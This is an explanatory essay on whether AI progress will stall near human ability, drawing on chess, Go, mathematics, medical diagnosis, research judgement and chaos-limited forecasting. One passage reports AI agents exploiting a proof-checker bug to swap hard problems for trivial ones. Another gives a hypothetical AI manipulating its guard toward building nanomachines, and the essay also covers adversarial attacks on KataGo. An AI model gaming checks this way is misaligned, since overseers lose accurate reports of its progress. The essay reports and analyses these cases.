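Large language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more common. Pretraining relies mostly on text written by people, and reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. People who expect progress to stall think that one or both stages will stop helping at about the human level.

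### Why AI might stall

Genewein and colleagues call one version of this worry the "abstraction barrier". Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because that takes an agent with experiences who can connect symbols to physical reality. A model that learns from human writing gets concepts such as force and cause from people. It can remember more than any person and recombine these concepts faster, but it may not be able to add to them. On this view, AI's test scores are rising quickly because it is mastering what people already know and can check, and the rise will slow when little of that is left to learn.

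They imagine a modern model that reads as much text as today's models do, but all of it from before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But nobody in Newton's time could have done that either. It took many scientists more than two centuries, and they had new instruments, so a fair test would let the model make observations too. Newton worked out universal gravitation from earlier knowledge, with the help of astronomers' records, so a model that couldn't do the same would fall short of the best people.

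A simpler worry is that the text will run out. Genewein and colleagues report that models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth learning from, and that some researchers expect a shortage within the decade. Models can write more text themselves, but when researchers naively train models on their own output repeatedly, performance levels off or gets worse.

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, which is that it depends on scoring answers well. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from tasks with "verifiable rewards", where a program can tell whether an answer is right. A program can test a piece of code, for example, but it can't tell whether a eulogy is moving or a merger is wise. Ord thinks performance may plateau where there is no such check, perhaps even with unlimited computing power. People can score the answers instead, but they may not recognise one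 that is better than any they could have given. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and expect it to get worse as AI improves, because comparing an AI's answers with human ones stops being useful once the AI's are better.

The current method may also have faults. Models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, partly because their training text isn't labeled to show how uncertain each statement is. They are also poor at representing what they don't know, and most stop learning when training ends. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers helps, but Genewein and colleagues say the gains soon level off. They add that the known faults have become less serious with each generation of models, and that nobody knows whether any will be impossible to fix.

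### Where the ceiling might be

Ord doesn't compare his six possible ceilings with the human level, but his reasons for each one make the comparison easy.

| Ceiling | Ord's reason | Any link to the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to experiment, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems | None known |
| Energy and matter | The Sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow | None known |
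| Silicon chips | The best possible chip may be far below the physical limits of computing | None known |
| Neural networks | The best possible network may be far below the best design for the same computing power | None known |
| Training data | The data leave out a lot, especially things that people can't put into words or that depend on context | Yes, because people produce most of the data |
| The starting AI | Flaws in the first system may stall the process early | Possibly, if that system is at about the human level |

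For the first four, a stall at the human level would be a coincidence, like the one Sotala doubted in the case of brains. A stall caused by training data would not be a coincidence, because the human level would itself be the cause. Nor would a stall at a ceiling that people impose on purpose, as OpenAI proposed in November. Without such a ceiling, the case for a stall at the human level depends mainly on the data.

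Ord's simplest model of a ceiling also suggests what a stall would look like. If *A* is a measure of ability and *K* is the ceiling, then

growth in *A* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

where *k* is a constant. When *A* is 1% of *K*, growth is 99% of what it would be without a ceiling, so the ceiling is almost invisible. When *A* is half of *K*, growth is half of what it would otherwise be, and at *K* it stops. If the human level is the ceiling in some field, then AI progress in that field should slow as it approaches the human level. In fields where AI has already passed people, we can check whether it did.

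### How a pupil can overtake its teachers

Copying people doesn't always limit a learner to their level. Suppose nine doctors each diagnose a condition correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A student who learns from all nine and goes with the majority will be right 90% of the time. A learner can also combine what a cardiologist knows with what a chemist knows. Neither method helps with mistakes that all the teachers share or concepts that none of them has, so this doesn't answer Lerchner.

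Text also records facts that its authors didn't choose. When a chemist reports the temperature at which a new compound melted, the number depends on the compound and may have surprised the chemist. A model that could reliably predict such numbers would be better at chemistry than the person who wrote the report. Training may not get that far, but the writers' own ability doesn't limit what can be learned from their writing.

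An AI can also improve without learning from people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, improved by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search then used the network to look several moves ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training adjusted the network to suggest those better moves without a search, which made the next search stronger, and the process repeated. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in a similar way. A model would use a lot of computing power to find a good answer, and the next model would learn to give that answer quickly.

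Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won. Most problems have no such rule, although simulations and automatic checks can sometimes take its place. Genewein and colleagues point to systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and a computer scores them. AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices without anyone having to know the answer in advance.

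Automatic checks are useful only while they are accurate. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and others in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Without those objections, anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agents were making rapid progress in mathematics.

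### Is the range from an ordinary person to a genius narrow?

If AI doesn't stop at the human level, it might pass through it very quickly. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for general readers, argues for this from the pace of evolution. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million more to get from chimpanzees to people. Getting from an average person to Einstein took no further evolution. The FAQ therefore suggests an imaginary scale of intelligence with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. If AI gained two points a year, it would take 15 years to get from rats to chimpanzees but only five to get from the village idiot to Einstein. That last step would take 70 years at the same rate on a scale that put the village idiot at 60, an average person at 100 and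 Einstein at 200.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects this reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She accepts that human brains are all very similar, but points out that the cleverest people might have better-working copies of the same design. She imagines a yard of rocket cars, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon. But an inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries away from building a rocket car, even if the slow and fast cars in the yard look alike.

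Grace's biological version of the argument concerns harmful mutations. If these cause much of the variation in human intelligence, people would vary widely however hard it was to design a better brain, because the variation would depend on how often mutations appear and how fast natural selection removes them. The width of the human range would then be little evidence of how long engineers will need to cross it. She allows that a better understanding of why people differ might support a stronger conclusion.

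A reader asked whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of one design. Grace replied that this would be strange, because the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has been able to design, and nobody would leave a good design broken. That reply was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, because developers have since made large gains by giving similar designs more data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power for AI, adjusted for improvements in efficiency, has been growing about tenfold a year. A small model and a large one can have similar designs but very different abilities, like Grace's cars.

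AI has crossed the human range much faster in some fields than in others. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Progress in language was much faster. In 2016, the *Superintelligence FAQ* could say that no AI was able to pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. An editor later added that GPT-4, released in 2023, scored better than 89% of people on the bar exam. Exam scores can overstate an AI's ability, since passing the bar exam is much easier than being a good lawyer, but AI still improved far more quickly at language over those seven years than it had at chess.

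Grace's objection therefore holds for chess, and it is a good reason not to infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. But it doesn't support the claim that progress will stop at the human level, because a program that takes forty years to get from beginner to champion and then keeps improving has still surpassed people.

### Chess and Go

Chess is the best place to look for a slowdown near the human level, because it has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when the first complete chess program had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a beginner. That rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. The crossing ended in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the human record of 2,882. Deep Blue had beaten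 Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

Over those 49 years, the best programs gained about 43 points a year. By 2020 the top rating was 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. Progress didn't slow at the human level, so that level was not a natural limit of the game. But chess programs did not depend on copying people's moves, so this result doesn't test whether learning from human text would hold AI to the human level.

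The best chess programs are now rated far above the best human player. Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings in December 2026 with 2,804 points (Sportal.bg, *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, 2026). The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates version 18 of Stockfish, a free chess program, at up to 3,665 points, depending on how much time it has. *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026) rates a nearly identical version at 3,876. The gap is between about 860 and 1,070 points, and under the usual rating formula even an 800-point gap means odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player.

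These gaps are rough, because the top programs now play only one another. Pohl warns that his figures aren't human Elo ratings and calls them "Celo" instead. A handicap gives a more direct comparison. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of his thinking time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. Version 18 is 225 points stronger than version 11 in the Index's slowest games, and the Stockfish team reports that version 19 is stronger by up to another 44.

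Chess programs may be approaching a different limit, far above human ability. In the Index's slowest games, Stockfish gained 123 points in the eighteen months to July 2021, but 44 in the two and a half years to January 2026. Strong programs also draw so often that Pohl starts their games from positions that favour White. Even so, about half of his 120,000 games ended in draws, and Black won fewer than 1%. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many chess players believe, the best programs may have few mistakes left to remove.

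Go programs crossed the human range more unevenly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 until 2017. But the last part was fast. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and that one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1 the following March. The programs had improved for decades, mostly gradually, but a professional who paid attention only when they became a threat had about six months' warning.

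Go is also a good test of whether human data hold AI back. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had learned partly from human games, as had the one that beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version that had learned only from self-play. It won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

People have improved as well, partly by studying the programs' moves. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match meant to show how much people had learned from AI. Shin, the world's strongest professional, still needed a handicap against KataGo, a leading Go program. 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match* reports that he won 2–1. In the final game he started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

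But superhuman Go programs have had weaknesses that a good human player would not have. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The program didn't play Go well, but it won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger. Human experts learned the trick and beat superhuman programs with it, and the weakness persisted even after further training against the attack. A program can therefore be far better than the best people in ordinary games and still lose to someone who has found a flaw to exploit, which matters most where opponents have time to look for one.

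### Mathematics

Mathematicians keep lists of problems that the best of them have tried and failed to solve. An AI that solves one has done something no person had managed, and people can check the proof. This happened several times in 2026.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this count can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Many people had worked on the problem over 80 years, so on this question the model did better than the whole field, and far better than a typical mathematician.

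By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn the coordinates of a point into new coordinates using only addition and multiplication. It was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the problem had been open for 87 years, and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

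The AI probably did not find the counterexample just by trying more candidates than people could. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao wrote that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Even so, a counterexample is an especially good target for a machine that can make many attempts, because it is a single object that anyone can check.

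Proofs are a different kind of test, because every step of a long argument has to hold. The forced Navier–Stokes result was one such proof, and it showed AI succeeding in the mathematics of fluids as well as in algebra and geometry. In November, a research system belonging to the startup Physical Superintelligence also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. In this case AI was ahead of the specialists in speed as well as in the result. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has certified the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on a human reader's judgment.

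The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI the same month, is the hardest case for anyone who expects AI progress to stall at the human level. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of the best mathematicians had tried to prove it, so nobody can plausibly say that it stayed open because talented people had overlooked it, as may be true of some of the more obscure problems that AI has solved.

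AI's successes in mathematics go beyond a few lucky results. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs formalised in Lean. A few famous successes alone could be misleading if AI had failed at thousands of other problems, and it has certainly failed at many, as have mathematicians.

These results don't refute Lerchner's abstraction barrier, as people stated all of the problems using concepts that people had invented, and a solution may combine existing ideas without adding a basic concept. But the results show that the barrier, if it exists, hasn't kept AI at the level of the best people, since recombining human concepts was enough to solve problems that had defeated them. AI may still be behind people at deciding which questions are worth asking, or at building a theory that mathematicians use for a century, because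 solving open problems doesn't test either ability.

### Medical diagnosis

Medicine has fewer clear answers than mathematics, but doctors can often establish later what was wrong with a patient. Microsoft relied on this to test MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosis, in a study described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests to gather the facts before settling on a diagnosis.

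| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the hard cases, the AI missed 17 diagnoses in every 100 and the physicians missed 64. The physicians could use reference materials on these cases, so the gap wasn't simply a matter of remembering rare diseases. Journals tend to publish strange cases, and an AI that did well only on those might be of little use in an ordinary hospital, so the second set, of typical cases, matters too. The AI's lead on those was smaller, but still 33 percentage points.

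The study compares AI with good professionals, who are much better than a typical person but not as good as the best. A generalist with a puzzling heart patient would normally call a cardiologist, and a hospital could put several specialists on a hard case. The simulation also left out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or examining a swollen abdomen by hand. So the results show that AI is well ahead of generalists at choosing questions and tests and reasoning from the answers, but not whether it would beat a team of specialists at the bedside.

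### Judging research proposals

AI has done much worse at telling which research ideas are good. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

With only 92 pairs, the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. It corresponds to about 55 matches, while guessing would average 46 and do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because this was the best of several models, and the best of several random guessers would also tend to score above 46. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These models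 were better than their predecessors at many other things, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable.

If people match the experts' labels only about 77% of the time, though, the experts must often be unsure or mistaken, and a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them. This could explain a score somewhat below the human one, but it is a poor explanation for scores near chance unless expert opinion about safety research is nearly worthless.

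AI is better at some kinds of research judgement than others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on tasks where a measured result shows which experiments were worth running. If Ord's worry about verifiable rewards is right, we would expect the two results to differ in this way, although the tests differ in other ways too.

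### Are fields with checkable answers a fair sample?

AI has gone furthest beyond people in chess, Go and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that coding, mathematics and most administrative work are unusually easy for AI because their solutions are easy to verify. "Most of what matters doesn't behave like that", he writes. If he is right, we can't infer much from success in mathematics about how good AI will become at running a company or negotiating a treaty.

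Fields where answers can be checked are an unfair sample of AI's abilities, for two reasons with opposite effects. Developers can train AI much more effectively where they can score its answers, so its record in those fields probably overstates how good it is elsewhere. But those are also the fields where we can most easily show that AI is better than people. If an AI gave wiser advice about marriage than any counsellor, we might take decades to find out, and many people would never be convinced. Some of the apparent difference in AI's ability between fields may therefore be a difference in how well we can measure it.

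The lack of quick feedback holds people back too. A chess player learns from thousands of finished games, but a diplomat may take part in only a few major negotiations and never learn what would have happened if she had made a different offer. People may therefore perform well below what is possible in such fields. A machine that learned mainly by copying diplomats would repeat many of their mistakes, while one that could learn from the records of every negotiation might avoid some of them.

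How easily a field's answers can be checked is also a matter of degree. Software can check a formal proof in seconds, a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, and a forecast about next year takes a year. AI's large lead in diagnosis suggests that it doesn't need an instant check to overtake good professionals. Finding out whether a research proposal was good may take several years and a lot of money, and usually nobody funds the rejected proposal for comparison. A research funder could let AI and experts choose separately from the same pairs of proposals, fund both proposals whenever they disagreed, and see which turned out better. Until somebody does something like this, TASTE can show that AI disagrees with experts about research, but not how often the experts are right.

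## Which tasks leave little room for anyone to do better than people?

AI could surpass people at chess and mathematics because there were better moves and new proofs to find. On some other tasks, the best possible performance may be close to what people already achieve, in which case no machine can beat them by much. If most important tasks were like this, an AI could be extremely intelligent and still do only slightly better than people at most of what matters.

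A task's headroom is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for a task to have very little headroom in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). It can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of a hard task, because nobody can plan for a ball that will bounce more than a few times before it comes back.

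A task that people have mastered is much easier to recognise than one that nobody could master. A computer can check every possible game of tic-tac-toe and confirm that careful players never lose. But when everybody does badly at something, the task may be impossible to do well, or people may not have found the right method yet.

AI can still do a task faster when there is little room to do it better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones. At the lower figure, an hour's computation would take about a third of a second. Even if each forecast were no more accurate, a forecaster could run thousands from slightly different starting points and count how many contained a storm.

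### How chaos limits prediction

Heninger and Johnson's argument for low ceilings rests on chaos. A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of its present state grow exponentially. A weather forecast starts from measurements of wind, temperature and pressure, all slightly wrong. A program uses them to calculate the weather a few minutes later, then uses that result to calculate the next few minutes, and so on. Each step enlarges the error it inherits. If the error doubles every *D* days, then

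error after *t* days = *e* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

where *e* is the error at the start. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *L*, at which the predicted weather resembles the real weather no more than a random day from the same season would. Solving for the time this takes gives

useful days = *D* × log₂(*L*/*e*)

Suppose that errors double every two days and that engineers make every measurement a thousand times more precise. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so the error takes about twenty days longer to reach *L*. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about twenty more days.

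| Improvement in precision | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1 million times | 39.9 |
| 1 billion times | 59.8 |

A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments or equations, but would gain just as little from them. Heninger and Johnson add that precision can't improve forever, because quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty unavoidable at the atomic scale, and chaos can enlarge even that.

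The table probably overstates how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Errors in small features such as single clouds double faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in precision may add less time to the forecast than the one before. If halving the starting error added two days the first time, one day the second time, half a day the third time, and so on, then endless halving would never add more than four days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that a turbulent fluid can have a fixed limit of this kind, and he called this the butterfly effect.

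Averages in chaotic systems are often predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but June will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

For decades, most meteorologists believed that nobody could forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and the two-week limit came from extrapolating that result.

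Much better models later gave a similar answer. In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) several times from starting points that differed by only a tenth of the normal measurement uncertainty. In one test, the main forecast made 15 days ahead missed a cold spell that hit northern Europe in January 2016. One of the near-identical runs predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold in the United States. The team estimated that useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days 30 years earlier, and that starting data ten times better would add at most five days.

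Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by using an AI weather model called GraphCast to search for starting points that would have led to good long forecasts. They took the best record of the atmosphere on a given day, ran GraphCast from it and compared the result with the weather that followed. Then they calculated which small changes to the starting point would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again, repeating the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. The changes were about the size of ordinary errors in weather records.

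Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting points required knowing the weather in advance. Some of the changes probably also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting points to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They conclude that starting points good enough for a month-long forecast exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

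Another reason for caution is that AI weather models seem to lack the butterfly effect. Chen and colleagues tested four of them and found that they poorly reproduced the fast early growth of very small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. A model trained on such data can learn how clouds affect storms on average without representing individual clouds, so the fast-growing errors in clouds never enter its forecast.

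They checked this with versions of Pangu-Weather that used different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors in it grew slowly. The version with one-hour steps gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster, closer to the rate in physics-based models. More steps also give a model's own mistakes more chances to build up, so this comparison alone wouldn't prove the explanation. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified simulation of the atmosphere, where the team controlled exactly which details the AI saw.

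If AI models leave out the process that is supposed to limit forecasts, a long forecast inside such a model is weak evidence that the real atmosphere has no such limit. Vonich and Hakim answer that they compared their forecasts with real weather, and that errors in small features may have little effect on large patterns. They may be right, but they chose their starting points to fit the real weather, so a forecast issued in advance would be a much better test.

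Anyone who calculates a limit on what superintelligence could do risks assuming a method that it need not use. This happened with weather forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a calculation that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models learned from about 40 years of records and now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general relationships, and can apply what happened in one region to another. So the estimate may have been reasonable for the method it assumed without applying to neural networks.

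The best evidence from weather forecasts issued in advance concerns the third and fourth weeks ahead. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, built a system that learns from a weather model's past errors and corrects its probabilities. In ECMWF's international contest in autumn 2025, their entry came first for temperature, rainfall and air pressure in both weeks. For rainfall, the models of all six official forecasting centres did worse than quoting the historical average. The winning entry scored 0.06 to 0.07, on a scale where the historical average scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

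This gain is real but small. Judah Cohen, one of the researchers, says in CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* that "the accuracy is modest". The system estimates whether a week will be warmer or wetter than usual, but can't predict whether it will snow on a particular Tuesday. We can't tell from its low score how much more accurate a better system could be.

Another recent estimate puts the limit about nine times higher than the old one. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes work by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth, who argue that forecasts could reach at most 129 days ahead, give or take seven. Sunlight has random details at the quantum level, so it brings noise into the atmosphere along with energy. They reason that by the time sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, none of the information in the starting measurements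 remains. Practical forecasts may fail long before that. Experts therefore disagree about whether forecasters are close to the limit, even for one of the most thoroughly studied chaotic systems.

### Limits from mathematics and physics

Genewein and colleagues list several other limits that would apply to any superintelligence, but add that these limits are rarely enough to determine whether a particular feat is possible. It is easier to tell whether each limit is anywhere near human performance.

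Some problems quickly become too large to solve by checking every possibility. A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to find the shortest route. With 25 deliveries it would need about 490 million years. Computer scientists suspect that no method can solve every problem of this kind quickly. That limit would apply to the worst cases, but most delivery rounds are much easier, partly because addresses cluster in towns. Ordinary routing software finds a route close to the shortest without checking them all. Cryptographers, however, try to design codes that are hard to break in almost every case.

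People face the same computational limits as AI and can check far fewer routes than a computer, so these limits give no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level. Some of them are also unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is a conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it.

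Other problems are impossible to solve in general, however much time is available. Turing proved that no computer can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever, and Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These results would favour people over machines only if human thought did something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, but this is speculative. Software engineers can still often prove that a particular program stops, and the mathematical results of 2026 show that machines could solve many previously unsolved problems.

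Missing information is the limit most likely to keep a superintelligent AI from doing much better than people. A genius is no better than anyone else at guessing the result of a fair coin toss. A brilliant doctor can't know the result of a blood test that nobody has done, though she may know which test to order. When people already use nearly all the information they have, more intelligence helps mainly by finding clues they overlooked or ways to learn more. Forecasts of human affairs also have some error that no forecaster could eliminate, though we need evidence to tell how much.

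The speed of light matters only for very large or very fast machines. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, so a machine spread over several continents would have noticeable delays. But people take about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, and a signal can cross a 100-metre-wide warehouse in a third of a microsecond.

Energy also seems to leave a lot of room. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. AI Impacts reports that, under this limit, the brain's power supply could support at most 10²² to 10²³ operations a second. Scaling up from the computing needed to do the retina's job gives an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. If that estimate is right, an ideal computer could do the brain's work with less than a millionth of its energy. Published estimates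 of the brain's computing vary far too widely for that ratio to be reliable. But a data centre can also use far more power than a brain, so energy is unlikely to stop AI at the human level.

### Planning around what nobody can predict

According to the argument from chaos, AI will stay near the human level because planning requires prediction, and chaos, which is common, makes predictions fail. Critics reply that this reasoning would also rule out things people have done in the same chaotic world, such as eradicating smallpox and landing on the Moon. To show that chaos will keep AI near our level, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly everything predictable that is worth finding. That is hard to believe while people are still making progress, as they are in forecasting the weather.

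The critics also deny that an agent has to predict a chaotic system to succeed, and pinball has become the standard example. If each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by five, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to roughly the size of the ball after twelve bounces. No player, however intelligent, could plan a shot that depended on where the ball would be after that.

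Good players therefore avoid such shots. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and send it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. Each catch makes the uncertainty small again, so it never grows over twelve bounces. Critics say that the best professionals can play this way until they are too tired to continue. AI Impacts concedes that a machine could outperform people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board. The ball's unpredictability therefore limits scores much less than it limits predictions of the ball's path.

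Frequent corrections can replace long-range prediction in many other tasks. A person can keep a broom balanced on a palm by moving the hand whenever the broom starts to tip, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning a minute from now. Corrections also make long plans more likely to succeed. A plan with 20 steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 12% of the time. If the planner can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step works 99% of the time and the plan succeeds 82% of the time. A machine that detects errors and reacts to them faster than people would have an advantage even if it could predict no further ahead.

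Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something to its guard that slightly changes the guard's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. After speaking to the guard, the AI cannot correct anything, so the uncertainty grows with every step. An AI that could keep in touch with the people involved and revise its plan would face a much easier problem.

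Planning around unpredictability takes resources, and it isn't always possible. A farmer choosing a planting date can't control the weather, but she can irrigate, buy insurance or sow a hardier crop. These all cost money, and a clever agent with few resources might not be able to afford them. Planning around the weather doesn't help someone whose job is to say in March what it will be on a certain day in July. An opponent may also be unpredictable on purpose, as an army is when it varies its patrol routes.

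### From single tasks to a general ceiling

According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that everyone has to rely on rules of thumb for long-term goals. If they are right, a large and important group of tasks leaves little room to do better than people. As evidence, they cite Swedish data suggesting that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that a person running a company with the help of narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

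AI Impacts doubts this conclusion. Companies and voters may accept somewhat less intelligence in leaders in exchange for charisma, which would produce the same data even if intelligence were very useful to leaders. Good rules of thumb are also hard to find, so the best possible performance may be far above human performance. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman may have shown that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than expected, but not that it would be close to zero. The Swedish data also cover only differences between people, so they provide little evidence about a mind well outside the human range.

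Heninger and Johnson say there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample room to do better than people, so they don't claim a general ceiling either. Tasks with low ceilings are mainly a problem for strict definitions of superintelligence. No machine can greatly exceed people at tic-tac-toe, so a definition that covers "virtually all tasks" has to leave such cases out.

A low ceiling also applies to everyone, so it can keep AI from getting far ahead of people at a task without putting people ahead of AI. Someone who plays ten careful games of tic-tac-toe and one game of chess against Stockfish will draw the first ten and almost certainly lose the chess game. More games of tic-tac-toe would shrink the average margin, but Stockfish would still win the match.

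## Have AI forecasting and persuasion levelled off near the best people?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance on these two important tasks.

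Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few other tasks do. They think people already make almost as few errors as possible at forecasting and persuasion, which depend heavily on chance. To prove them wrong, AI would have to beat trained people, preferably working in teams and using simple automated tools. They admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience in persuaders and poor calibration in forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

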